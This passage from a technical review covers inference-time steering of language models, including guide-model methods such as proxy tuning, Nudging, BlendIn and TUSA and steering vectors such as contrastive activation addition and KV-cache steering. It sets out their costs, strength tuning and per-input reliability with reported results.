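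*Contrastive Decoding* (2022) uses a small model only as a negative example. It picks the token whose log-probability under a large model most exceeds its log-probability under the small one. A token with a probability of one in ten thousand under the large model and one in a million under the small one would get a very high score, so the method considers only tokens with at least a set fraction of the top token's probability under the large model. *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (2022) gives GPT2-XL and GPT2-Small as a typical pair.

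In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) applied the DExperts formula to instruction tuning and called the method proxy tuning. They guided untuned Llama 2 models of 13 and 70 billion parameters with the tuned and untuned 7-billion-parameter versions. For programming, the tuned guide was a 7-billion-parameter code model. The table gives results for the largest model, in per cent.

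| Test | Unguided 70B | Tuned 7B alone | Guided 70B | Tuned 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions (win rate) | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Maths (GSM8K) | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| True and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
| Python functions (CodexEval) | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 |

Liu and colleagues report that proxy tuning closes 88% of the gap between the unguided and tuned 70-billion-parameter models, averaged over five instruction-tuning scores. It closes only about half of the gap on GSM8K, but on TruthfulQA the guided model scores higher than the tuned one.

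On one programming test, the guided 70-billion-parameter model barely beats the 7-billion-parameter code model, and on a second it scores lower (50.6% against 53.6%). An operator would do better to run the small code model alone. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger-scale general pretraining adds little once a model has been tuned for a particular field.

As the guidance strength α rose from 0.2 to 2 on TruthfulQA, the share of true answers kept growing, but the share of informative answers peaked at α = 0.4, perhaps because the model then declined to answer more often.

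### Nudging

Proxy tuning changes the most likely token at only 14 to 25% of positions, which suggests that much of the guides' work is unnecessary. Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, use a single tuned guide and consult it only where the large model is unsure:

1. The large model writes until the probability of its top next token falls below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4.
2. The guide continues the text for a few tokens.
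3. The program keeps the first word of this continuation. If the guide has ended the answer, the program keeps the whole continuation and stops.
4. Otherwise, the large model resumes after the inserted word.

The gate resembles the entropy gate used to decide when to consult a value model. Fei and colleagues chose this gate after comparing untuned models with their tuned versions. Only 11% of all positions fell below a threshold of 0.5, but they included over 80% of the positions where the tuned model's choice was not among the untuned model's top three. The inserted words are mostly formatting and transitions, such as "Great" or "Here".

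The next table shows average accuracy on 11 tests of reasoning and knowledge.

| Large model | Unguided | Guide alone | Nudging | Large model, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 33.8% | 42.5% (7B) | 57.9% | 56.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12.4% | 55.7% (2B) | 70.3% | 74.4% |
| OLMo 7B | 28.9% | 31.3% (1B) | 40.8% | 39.2% |

The guide model supplied only about 10% of the tokens. In a smaller comparison, Nudging beat proxy tuning by 5 to 10 points for all three model families. The unguided scores are low partly because untuned models often fail to follow the instruction at all, so some of the gain from guidance comes from getting the model to answer in a usable form.

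### What a second model costs

Proxy tuning adds two forward passes per token. If the models run one after another, the time should grow roughly with their total number of parameters, so the relative overhead depends on the size of the guides relative to the guided model. Liu and colleagues measured the slowdown against a tuned model of the same size.

| Guided model | Parameters with two 7B guides | Expected slowdown | Measured slowdown |
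|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | 27 billion | 2.1 times | 2.3 to 2.5 times |
| 70B | 84 billion | 1.2 times | 1.4 to 1.6 times |

In a pilot test, running the three models in parallel nearly removed the delay, but it used three GPUs instead of one.

The guides' weights take up about 28 GB at two bytes per parameter, and each guide needs its own KV cache, which can be larger than the guided model's. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 stores 512 KiB per token, while the 70-billion-parameter version stores 320 KiB because its attention heads share keys and values. For a text of 4,096 tokens, using two of the smaller models to guide the larger one raises the total cache from 1.25 to 5.25 GiB.

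Nudging needs one guide model and one extra cache. The guide must process everything the large model writes, but it can process many tokens in a single pass. With a 7-billion-parameter guide and caching, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 ran at 87% of its normal throughput. Fei and colleagues also report that Nudging ran 18.6 times faster than proxy tuning, but neither program cached earlier text, so the figure is weak evidence about well-built systems.

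Proxy tuning also shortens training. On the same four GPUs, tuning a 7-billion-parameter guide for GSM8K took 2 hours 35 minutes, while training a small set of added weights for the 70-billion-parameter model took over 39 hours. But the directly trained model solved more problems (63.0%, against 53.9% with proxy tuning) and does not need guides to generate text.

Logit arithmetic also needs scores for the whole vocabulary, which many commercial services don't provide. When Liu and colleagues guided GPT-3.5, they could see only its top five tokens, so they had to restrict the test to multiple-choice questions, where accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%.

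The models must normally share a vocabulary as well, since the program adds their scores token by token. Nudging avoids this by passing whole words. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes the shared-vocabulary requirement from proxy tuning by combining predictions for bytes instead of tokens. With this method, a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models guided an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the guided Llama consistently beat both the unguided Llama and the small tuned model.

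### When the guide is wrong

Nudging always accepts the guide's word once the gate opens, even if the large model's own choice would have been better. On questions about dates, the unguided OLMo 7B scored 15.2% and its guide 4.3%. Together they scored 6.0%. (Tuning the large model directly also lowered its score, to 9.8%, so the guide's small size may be only part of the problem.)

One bad token can also make later ones worse, because both models continue from it. *To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) describes a maths problem in which the guide inserted a plus sign instead of a minus sign. The error made later steps less certain, so the gate opened more often and the guide supplied 28% of the tokens, compared with 12% when a more reliable guide worked on the same problem.

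One study tested Nudging with nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on six benchmarks. The choice of guide made a large difference. On 100 GSM8K problems, an untuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 solved 11% alone, 59% with a 1-billion-parameter Gemma guide, and 27% with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen guide. The share of the guide's tokens that were among the large model's 50 most likely tokens did not predict which pairs would work.

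On three of the six benchmarks, model pairs with more interventions did significantly worse. Gan and colleagues suggest treating an intervention rate above 20% as a warning, and an operator can estimate the rate on a small sample. Capping the rate at 15% lowered accuracy for all four pairs they tried, because the cap also removed good suggestions.

#### Weighting the guide by its confidence

Gan and colleagues' own method, BlendIn, uses the same gate as Nudging but mixes the two models' probabilities:

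blended probability = w · guide + (1 − w) · large model

w = g/(g + b) + 0.1 · (large model's probability for the guide's top token)

Here g and b are the top probabilities of the guide and the large model, and the program caps w at 1. Suppose the large model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28, and the guide gives them 0.33, 0.30 and 0.37. Nudging would insert the third token. BlendIn gives the guide a weight of 0.52, which makes the blended probabilities 0.35, 0.32 and 0.33, so the large model's first choice is still the most likely token.

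The paper reports improvements of up to 50%, a figure based on 100 prompts from XSTest, a safety test, on which one pair of models improved its score from 0.10 to 0.15. On the full test, the same pair scored 0.90 with both BlendIn and Nudging. Across three pairs and three full test sets, BlendIn showed no difference from Nudging on GSM8K and never gained more than two points on the others, and every gain was smaller than the margin of error.

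Another reason for doubt is that the Qwen-guided Llama scores 0.12 on GSM8K with the default settings in the sensitivity analysis, but 0.29 in the main results on what appears to be the same test.

BlendIn can reduce the influence of an unsure guide, but it doesn't protect against a confident guide that is wrong. The gate opens only when b is below 0.4, so a guide with a top probability of 0.9 gets a weight of at least 0.69. Its token then has a blended probability of at least 0.62, so the program always chooses it.

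#### Consulting the guide only when it is certain

*Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the gate depend on the guide's certainty instead of the large model's. The guide is a network of 4 million parameters rather than a language model. It takes the large model's last activation and outputs probabilities for accepting or rejecting the proposed token. An earlier method, MARA, uses this network at every token, although the network's output is often close to 50:50.

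The new method, TUSA (trust-based uncertainty sparse alignment), works as follows:

1. The large model proposes a token.
2. The program measures the guide's confidence as log 2 minus the entropy of its two probabilities. A 90:10 split scores 0.37 and a 60:40 split only 0.02.
3. It multiplies the confidence by a rarity score for the token, which is low for words such as "the" and high for words such as "trafficking".
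4. If the product is below a multiple of its average over the last ten tokens, the program keeps the token.
5. Otherwise the guide decides. If it rejects the token, the program tries the next most probable one and repeats the check.

Zhu and colleagues tested TUSA on five Llama and Mistral models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using three sets of harmful requests and two sets of general instructions. An answer won a comparison only if a judge model rated it both more helpful and more harmless. A mixed result counted as a tie. Against MARA, TUSA's win rate minus its loss rate averaged between 3 and 7 percentage points on the harmful requests and about 5 on the general instructions.

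Despite these gains, TUSA's answers to harmful requests were less harmless than MARA's in nine of the fifteen combinations of model and test. For the second Mistral version on one test, harmlessness fell by 19.6 points while helpfulness rose by 28.9. An operator who mainly wants to prevent harmful answers may therefore prefer to consult the guide at every token.

The choice of tokens seems to matter, since TUSA beat a version that consulted the guide at random tokens by 6 to 12 points on average. TUSA cut guide evaluations by 70% but saved almost no time, because generation and ranking by the large model took up 94% of the total. Zhu and colleagues also tuned the settings separately for each model and test, so fixed settings might do less well.

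### Two versions of the same model

*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) argues that preference training leaves some of the original model's behavior in place, so comparing the tuned and untuned models can give a better answer than running the tuned model alone, even when the two are the same size.

The three-answer example of the tilted distribution shows why. At β = 1, a perfectly tuned model gives B a higher probability (0.38) than C (0.34), although C has the higher reward, because B was more probable under the original model. Dividing each answer's tuned probability by its original one gives 0.46 for A, 1.26 for B and 3.43 for C, so C ranks first.

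Alignment-Aware Decoding applies this division at every token:

1. Run the model from before preference training and the model from after it on the same text.
2. Keep the tokens that have at least 10% of the top token's probability under the tuned model.
3. Pick the one with the highest ratio of tuned to untuned probability.

This is logit arithmetic with unlimited strength, so only the filter in step 2 keeps the text fluent. The method is designed for models tuned with DPO, whose training objective treats the logarithm of this ratio as a reward.

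On two public OLMo 2 models, a GPT-4 judge preferred the method to ordinary decoding from the tuned model in 71.5% of comparisons at 7 billion parameters and 75.2% at 13 billion. The judge preferred the method to logit arithmetic with a finite strength in only 58.1% and 55.8% of comparisons, so using the ratio at all accounts for much of the benefit.

In a study with a 3-billion-parameter Llama, 40 human raters chose the new method over ordinary decoding 58.7% of the time, whereas GPT-4 had chosen it 76% of the time for the same kind of model. If the 502 human judgements were spread evenly over the four comparisons, the standard error is about 4 points, so the human preference is only just distinguishable from chance.

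The results depend on which two models are contrasted. When Berdoz and colleagues replaced the original 8-billion-parameter model with a general 3-billion-parameter one, the average reward on one dataset fell from 19.27 to 10.88, below the 13.64 from ordinary decoding. Results were mixed for models trained by reinforcement learning with an external reward model, and gains were smaller when preference training had updated all the weights. With a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen, the GPT-4 judge preferred ordinary decoding in one of two tests.

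The second model doubles the computation. Throughput fell to about half on one GPU and to about three quarters on two, so the method is comparable to Best-of-2 in efficiency. It achieved a higher reward than Best-of-2 in all 24 main combinations of model and dataset.

### When confidence is misleading

Nudging, BlendIn and TUSA all use a model's confidence to decide which model's prediction to trust. This works if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the tokens it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct. But many next tokens are neither correct nor incorrect. An answer can begin with "The", "In" or "Here", so the top probability is low even when the model has the right facts. Confidence is more informative when only one continuation is acceptable, such as the result of a sum.

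In their work on Nudging, Fei and colleagues show that a model tends to disagree with its tuned version when it is unsure, which doesn't establish that the unsure model is wrong. They acknowledge that the method assumes good calibration. Tuning can also introduce errors. When asked for the final state of a coin after several people had flipped it or left it alone, large tuned models often answered that the chance was 50%. Nudging scored 19 to 31 points higher than those models on this task.

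Confidence values from different models may not be comparable. Zhu and colleagues rescale their guide's logits before measuring its confidence, and the best scaling factor was 1.0 to 1.2 for one Llama model but 1.6 to 1.8 for one Mistral model. BlendIn compares the raw top probabilities of two models, so it may favour the more overconfident one.

If the large model is confidently wrong, the gates in Nudging and BlendIn stay closed and the guide has no influence, even if it would have been right. Proxy tuning can still correct such an error because it applies the guides' predictions at every token. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the untuned Llama 2 leaned towards a conspiracy theory when asked who "really" caused 9/11, and adding the difference between the guides changed the answer to terrorists. But if a model gives a wrong token 99% probability and the right one 1%, that difference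 must favour the right token by more than 4.6 logits to make it the more likely of the two.

No method in this section can reliably detect an error that both models make with confidence. In proxy tuning, a misconception that survived the small model's tuning largely cancels out in the subtraction, so the large model's error remains. Agreement between the models is also weak evidence that a prediction is correct if they learned from similar text. Suppose the large model is wrong in 10% of its confident predictions and the guide in 20%. Both would be wrong 2% of the time if their errors were independent, but 10% of the time if the guide shared all of the large model's errors. None of these studies measured how often the errors coincide. To catch shared errors, a system needs information that neither model supplied, such as a retrieved document, a calculation or the result of a software test.

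## Building, tuning and running a steering vector

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a program adds to a language model's activations to make a behaviour more or less likely. This takes almost no extra computation, whereas guiding the model with a second one adds forward passes and memory use. However, inefficient software can make the addition slow, an operator may have to test thousands of answers to find a suitable strength for the vector, and each new behaviour requires its own example data.

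### From examples to a vector

The usual method compares the model's activations on texts that show a behaviour with its activations on texts that don't:

1. Collect positive examples, such as polite answers, and negative examples, such as rude answers to the same questions.
2. Run the model on each text and record the activation h at one chosen layer, either at the last token or averaged over all tokens.
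3. Average the positive activations, average the negative ones, and subtract.
4. During generation, multiply the result by a steering strength α and add it to the activation at that layer.

v = mean of positive activations − mean of negative activations

steered activation = h + α · v

In 2023, Turner and colleagues built a steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and called the method activation addition, according to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026). In 2024, Rimsky and colleagues averaged the difference in activations over many pairs, a version known as contrastive activation addition (CAA).

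Suppose an activation has only two numbers. Two positive examples have activations (1, 2) and (5, 2), and two negative ones have (−1, 0) and (3, 0). The means are (3, 2) and (1, 0), so their difference is v = (2, 2). A new token with activation (1, 0.5) moves to (2, 1.5) at α = 0.5. At α = 2 it moves to (5, 4.5), where the second number is more than twice as large as in any of the examples. The later layers then process an activation unlike those the model normally produces. A negative α moves the activation in the opposite direction.

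Any consistent difference between the two sets of texts ends up in the vector. If the polite answers are also longer, the vector will probably lengthen answers too. Matched pairs reduce this problem. The negative examples don't have to show the opposite behaviour; in many of their experiments, Taimeskhanov and colleagues used text that the model wrote from an empty prompt.

#### Difference of means and probes

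A probe is a small classifier trained to distinguish positive activations from negative ones. It estimates the probability that an activation h is positive as 1 / (1 + exp(−w · h)), and the trained weights w can serve as the steering vector.

A probe and the difference of means can give quite different directions. In the example above, the second number alone separates the groups, since it is always 2 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. With continued training, the probe's direction therefore approaches (0, 1), while the difference of means points equally along both axes. The direction that best separates the groups isn't necessarily the change that turns one kind of answer into the other.

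The length of a probe's weight vector also depends on how the probe was trained. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, found that probe vectors needed strengths about 20 times larger than difference-of-means vectors on two models. On a third model, the probe vectors needed less than a twentieth of the strength they needed on the other two. The strength α therefore means little without the vector's length, because steering moves the activation by α times that length.

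### Why a simple addition can be slow

The additions themselves are a negligible part of a forward pass, so if steering noticeably slows a model down, the software is usually responsible.

Servers get much of their speed from processing many requests at once. *GAUSS* (2026) describes how modern servers keep their batches full through continuous batching, which can replace a finished request with a waiting one after any token. Older software waits for the longest answer in a batch to finish before accepting new requests.

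vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, has continuous batching, but *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) points out that the standard package doesn't let users change a model's internal states. Many researchers therefore steer models in the more flexible but slower Transformers library. They usually do so with hooks, which are small functions that run after a chosen layer.

Adding hooks to vLLM can create its own problems. The code in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) has to turn off CUDA graphs for its hook to run. These graphs are recorded sequences of GPU operations that a program can replay without issuing each one separately. vLLM also stores the activation in two parts, so the steering code in *VERS* (2026) has to edit their sum.

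#### EasySteer

Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) built a steering program called EasySteer into vLLM. They compared it with three earlier frameworks by running a 1.5-billion-parameter model on an A6000 GPU and steering all 28 layers at every token. The table gives tokens per second for answers of up to 2,048 tokens.

| Program | One request at a time | Batched requests |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM without steering | 68 | 7,563 |
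| EasySteer | 57 | 7,074 |
| repeng | 35 | 317 |
| pyreft | 28 | 653 |
| EasyEdit2 | 34 | not supported |

With batching, EasySteer is 10.8 times as fast as pyreft and 22.3 times as fast as repeng. For single requests, it is only 1.6 to 2.0 times as fast as the three frameworks it was compared with. Most of the speed-up therefore comes from vLLM's batching, which is just as available without steering.

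Compared with unsteered vLLM, steering all layers lowers throughput by 6.5% for batched requests and 16% for single ones. Steering only one layer lowers it by 4% and 14%. Since 28 additions lower throughput only slightly more than one does, most of the remaining overhead seems to come from managing the intervention.

Xu and colleagues used vectors of zeros in these tests so that every program would generate the same number of tokens. This makes the comparison fair but leaves out the effect of steering on answer length. In another experiment, a vector meant to reduce excessive reasoning cut the number of tokens by 40%, which would save far more time than adding the vector takes.

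#### Editing the cache once

KV-cache steering avoids intervening at every token. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, use it to make small models reason step by step. Their positive prompts contain worked examples with reasoning, and their negative prompts contain the same examples with only the answers. They compute the average difference between the cached keys and between the cached values at the last prompt token, separately for each layer. The program then does the following for each new request:

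1. Process the prompt as usual and fill the KV cache.
2. Add the key and value differences, each with its own strength, to the cache at the last prompt position in every layer.
3. Generate the answer without further changes.

Belitsky and colleagues measured about 10 milliseconds per token for both the unguided model and cache steering, and about 15 for activation steering, on an H100 GPU with one request at a time. The gap was larger at a batch size of 16. Adding a vector doesn't take 5 milliseconds, half the time of a complete decoding step, so most of the gap is overhead from the Python library they used for activation steering. In EasySteer, steering one layer added only about 2 milliseconds per token, although on different hardware and with a different model.

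Cache steering was more accurate than activation steering in 19 of 24 combinations of model and reasoning test, and more accurate than the unguided model in 20. But it made answers longer. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 averaged 297 tokens per answer instead of 156, so answers took nearly twice as long even though the time per token was unchanged.

Belitsky and colleagues argue that activation steering is less stable than cache steering because its repeated additions to the activations build up over layers and tokens, whereas a cached position stays fixed after the edit. Cache steering can still be too strong. When they used it to impose a format that begins with "Strategy:", half of the answers repeated that word in a loop, possibly because they had not tuned the strength for each format.

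*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes a related method that rescales cached values once after prefill and also adds no computation per generated token.

### Why steered and unsteered requests need separate caches

Many requests to a server begin with the same text, such as a company's standard instructions. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes how the program avoids processing this text repeatedly. The program divides the KV cache into blocks, which hold 16 tokens by default according to *PrefixBench-H100* (2026), and gives each block an identifier computed from its tokens and the previous block's identifier. A new request can reuse any stored block with a matching identifier.

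Reusing cached keys and values works because the same model and the same tokens normally produce the same keys and values. Steering the prompt changes the keys and values in all later layers, so a system that identifies cached blocks only by their tokens could give a steered cache to an unsteered request, or the reverse. One customer's steering could then affect another's answers without any error message.

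The identifier must therefore include the vector, the layer and the strength. vLLM already adds similar information to the identifier for images and for LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights. It also accepts a "cache salt", a value that restricts reuse to requests with the same salt. An operator could assign a different salt to each steering setting.

This prevents mix-ups but reduces sharing. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the cache for a 2,000-token prompt takes 250 MiB. Ten customers with the same prompt and different steering settings would need ten copies, or 2.4 GiB, and the model would have to process the prompt ten times.

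Steering only the generated tokens keeps the prompt's cache unchanged, so all customers can share it. But if the steering strength changes between turns of a conversation, the model can reuse cache entries computed at the old strength, because vLLM also caches full blocks of generated text. KV-cache steering is easier to combine with shared prompts because it changes only one position, so the program only has to copy the block containing that position before editing it.

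### Finding a layer and a strength

Building a vector from 100 examples takes 100 forward passes. Choosing where and how strongly to apply it takes much more computation, because the model has to generate full answers at each setting and someone has to judge them.

For their comparison with activation steering, Belitsky and colleagues tried three strengths at several middle layers of each model, which gave 21 combinations for the smallest model. They then used the best combination on the full test. Activation steering experiments took up to six hours each, while most of their other runs took less than an hour. Testing 45 strengths on 50 prompts at a single layer would require 2,250 answers for one behaviour.

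Cache steering also needs tuning. On a science test with the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, accuracy ranged from 53.1% to 55.7% as the number of example pairs varied between 100 and 1,000. This range is wider than the gain from steering in the main results, where accuracy rose from 53.7% to 55.0%.

#### Too little and too much

Fan and colleagues measured how narrow the useful range of steering strengths can be. Their dataset, ASTEER, contains about 1.4 million steered answers, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts on three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. They tested 45 strengths for difference-of-means vectors and 18 for probe vectors.

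A judge model, GPT-5-nano, gave each answer one of three labels:

- Under-steering: the answer is coherent but doesn't show the concept.
- Success: the answer shows the concept and still responds sensibly to the prompt.
- Over-steering: the answer is incoherent or no longer responds to the prompt.

If the concept is "contains emojis", for instance, an answer with no emojis is under-steered and one that consists only of emojis is over-steered. The judge's labels agreed well with human annotators' labels (Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

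As strength increases, under-steering becomes less common and over-steering more common, so success rises and then falls. The next table gives the percentage of successful answers. Fan and colleagues excluded combinations of prompt and concept for which the unguided model already succeeded.

| Model | Vector | All concepts | Format and wording | Tone and structure | Persona and topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
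| Qwen3-1.7B | Difference of means | 18.7 | 10.3 | 24.1 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Probe | 10.7 | 6.9 | 13.2 | 12.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Difference of means | 22.2 | 12.2 | 29.7 | 27.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Probe | 23.2 | 14.7 | 29.8 | 26.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Difference of means | 16.1 | 9.2 | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Probe | 18.4 | 10.4 | 24.5 | 21.8 |

The overall rates of 11 to 23% are averages over every strength tried, including those much too weak or too strong, rather than success rates at the best strength. A vector that worked on every prompt at five of the 45 strengths and never at the others would average only 11%, yet an operator who chose one of those five would always succeed. The averages therefore show how easily steering fails when the strength is badly chosen.

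These results also don't show which type of vector is better. Difference of means did clearly better on Qwen, and probes did slightly better on the other two models, but the two types were tested over different ranges of steering strength.

Formatting was the hardest category to steer for all three models. It includes requirements such as using exactly three bullet points, which Fan and colleagues expected to be almost impossible to achieve by steering. Adding a fixed vector may make lists more likely, but it gives the model no obvious way to count the items.

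The best range of steering strengths varied a lot between concepts. Some concepts went from under-steering to over-steering within a small interval, while others allowed a wide range, so an operator has to repeat the search for each one. The best range varied less between prompts, although some inputs respond poorly at any fixed strength.

### What theory says about strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain this rise and fall with a simplified model. They treat each concept as a separate group of tokens and assume that each context contains tokens from only one concept. They also assume that the language model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly.

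Let M(z) be token z's average log-probability after the positive examples minus its average after the negative ones. Under these assumptions, steering changes the token's probability as follows:

steered probability of z = p(z) · exp(α · M(z)) / sum over all tokens

This is a tilted distribution for the next token, with M as the reward and α in place of 1/β. The following table gives an example in which token 1 is unrelated to the concept and tokens 2 and 3 belong to it.

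| Strength | Token 1, M = 0 | Token 2, M = 1 | Token 3, M = 2 | Concept in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Token 2 belongs to the concept, but its probability peaks at α = 1.3 and then falls. A token gains probability only while its M is above the current average, and that average rises with the steering strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens have a single peak, and that unrelated tokens peak before related ones. Only the tokens with the highest M keep gaining. The total probability of the concept rises along an S-shaped curve, so strong steering produces the concept, but the variety of words shrinks as the strength increases.

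They also prove that steering makes the model worse at predicting its training text. For small strengths, the increase in its average prediction error (cross-entropy) is

increase ≈ ½ · α² · (average variance of M)

In the example, the error rises by 0.0017 at α = 0.1 and by 0.0069 at α = 0.2, about four times as much. A little steering therefore does little damage, but the damage grows quickly as α increases. The paper concludes that steering necessarily reduces overall performance. This follows almost directly from the assumption of perfect training, since any change to a perfect predictor makes it worse. Steering could still improve answers on a particular task.

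Real models also rescale the activation to a standard size before computing the logits. If α · v is much larger than everything else in the activation, the rescaled activation depends almost entirely on the direction of α · v. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits then approach fixed values that don't depend on the prompt, so the prediction error levels off.

Experiments on eleven models and twelve concepts mostly matched these predictions. At very high strength, a vector for joy made words such as "happiness" and "laughter" the most likely next tokens. The probability of a concept usually followed an S-shaped curve, but sometimes punctuation marks became the most likely tokens and the text degenerated.

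The paper suggests choosing a strength by first finding the point where the output clearly breaks down, then searching below it for the strength that produces the most of the desired behaviour within a set limit on prediction error. This narrows the search, but the model still has to generate answers and someone has to judge them. The strength at which the behaviour peaks also shifts with the context, so a limit on strength that suits one prompt may be too high for another.

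### A sudden loss of coherence

In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) show how quickly text can break down. They steered models towards one of two opposing values, such as self-direction or security, in ten-turn conversations about decisions like leaving a stable job. A second model played the user. A judge model scored each answer's coherence from 0 to 100, ignoring whether the advice was good.

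The table shows average coherence for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 when the simulated user favoured the value that the steering promoted. Without steering, coherence averaged about 93.

| Steered towards | Strength 3 | Strength 4 | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 90.3 | 28.5 | 11.6 |
| Self-direction | 92.4 | 91.0 | 69.4 |
| Universalism | 87.6 | 24.5 | 10.8 |
| Power | 92.9 | 84.8 | 58.4 |

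When the vector steers toward security, coherence falls from 90.3 to 11.6 as strength rises from 3 to 5, with most of the loss between 3 and 4. The model repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. Steering toward self-direction uses the same vector with the opposite sign, and the text is still fluent at strength 4. Testing one direction therefore provides little information about the other.

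Stronger steering didn't reliably produce more of the intended value. Between strengths 4 and 5, the measured shift towards security changed only from −0.33 to −0.35, while coherence fell from 28.5 to 11.6. This fits the theory that very strong steering pushes the model towards a fixed output.

Liscio and colleagues chose strength 4 for their main tests because it was the lowest with a clear effect on this model. So for security, none of the three strengths seems to have produced both a clear effect and coherent text. Adjusting the strength during the conversation only delayed the collapse.

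Steering may be able to do better than these results. Liscio and colleagues tried only three strengths per model and acknowledge that searching more finely, or choosing the layer separately for each method, might find better settings. But a search in steps of 1 would miss any useful range between strengths 3 and 4, and a finer search requires more test runs.

### Predicting failure from the first tokens

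SteerBoost, which Fan and colleagues trained on ASTEER, reduces the cost of the search by predicting the outcome before the model has finished an answer:

1. Generate the first six tokens with steering and record the activations at several layers.
2. Run the unsteered model once over the same text.
3. Compare the two sets of activations. The measurements include how far steering moved them and how closely the change follows the steering vector.
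4. Pass these measurements to an ensemble of decision trees, which predicts under-steering, success or over-steering.

The comparison isolates the effect of steering because both runs process the same tokens. The first two generated tokens supplied more than 75% of the predictive information for difference-of-means vectors. The direction the activations moved was more informative than how far they moved.

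Fan and colleagues measured accuracy with the macro-F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and gives the three outcomes equal weight. For difference-of-means vectors, SteerBoost scored about 0.80 on new combinations of familiar concepts and prompts, and about 0.70 on concepts absent from its training data. It correctly labelled 87 to 93% of over-steered answers, but mislabelled 20 to 37% of successful ones as under-steered. It is therefore better at ruling out excessive strengths than at finding the lowest strength that works.

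To find a strength for a prompt, the program ranks all the candidate strengths by their predicted chance of success. It generates full answers in that order and stops at the first success or after 20 attempts. This method found a working strength about 98% as often as a search over every strength, with 11% of the tokens. It used about 40% as many tokens as a simpler search that starts at the lowest strength and stops at the first success.

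Those savings don't include the compute needed to produce the training data. Generating the answers for one model and one type of vector took about a day and a half on 15 GPUs, or more than 22 GPU-days. An operator who needs only a few behaviours would do better with an ordinary search. The method still needs a judge to recognise success, and finding a working strength within 20 attempts doesn't mean the first attempt will be good.

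### Data for each new behaviour

The amount of example data varies widely. Fan and colleagues generated 50 positive and 50 negative texts per concept, or 15,000 texts for 150 concepts. Belitsky and colleagues used 200 pairs for activation steering, with reasoning written by GPT-4o. Taimeskhanov and colleagues usually generated 500 texts of 300 tokens on each side, or 300,000 tokens per concept, but they also tested ten texts per side.

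A model can easily write the texts used to build a steering vector if the behaviour is easy to describe, such as politeness or the use of emojis. Subtler behaviours may need human labels. Liscio and colleagues used three existing datasets with about 67,000 labelled texts, one of which involved 681 crowd workers. Running the models over these texts and saving the activations took three to six hours per model. They also used the data to train the probe that measured their results, so only part of this effort went into the steering vectors.

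Operators can sometimes reuse existing vectors. EasySteer includes them for eight kinds of application, and it can also load directions from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn many directions from unlabelled activations. But a vector fits only the model and layer it came from, because each model arranges its activations differently. An operator who switches models can keep the example texts but has to recompute the vectors and search again for a layer and a strength.

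## Why a steering vector works on some inputs and fails on others

Even with a carefully chosen layer and strength, a steering vector can shift the model's behavior in the wrong direction on some inputs. These failures don't show up in the average effect when the vector works strongly on other inputs. Researchers have therefore measured the effect on each input separately, and in 2026 they tested several explanations for why it varies.

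### Steerability as a slope

Steerability is how much a behaviour score changes per unit of steering strength. To measure it, a program steers the model at several strengths, scores the behaviour each time and takes the slope of a straight line fitted to the scores. The table shows two inputs at three strengths.

| | Strength −1 | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
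| Input 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Average | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The vector moves half of the inputs the wrong way, but it seems to work because the average rises steadily. Researchers call an input anti-steerable if its slope is negative.

For multiple-choice questions, the score is usually a logit difference, which is the logit of the answer that shows the desired behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. A slope of 1.5 then means that each unit of steering strength multiplies the odds of the desired answer by about 4.5. The model may still give the same answer, because if the logit difference starts at −4, one unit of steering raises the desired answer's probability only from 2% to 8%.

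### How common the failures are

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, by Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), is the founding study of this problem. They built difference-of-means vectors for 40 datasets, most of which contained 1,000 multiple-choice questions about one opinion or behaviour. They tested the vectors at seven strengths on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5. In several datasets, nearly half of the inputs were anti-steerable, meaning that the vector pushed the model away from the intended behaviour. Some datasets had two clusters of inputs, one of them anti-steerable.

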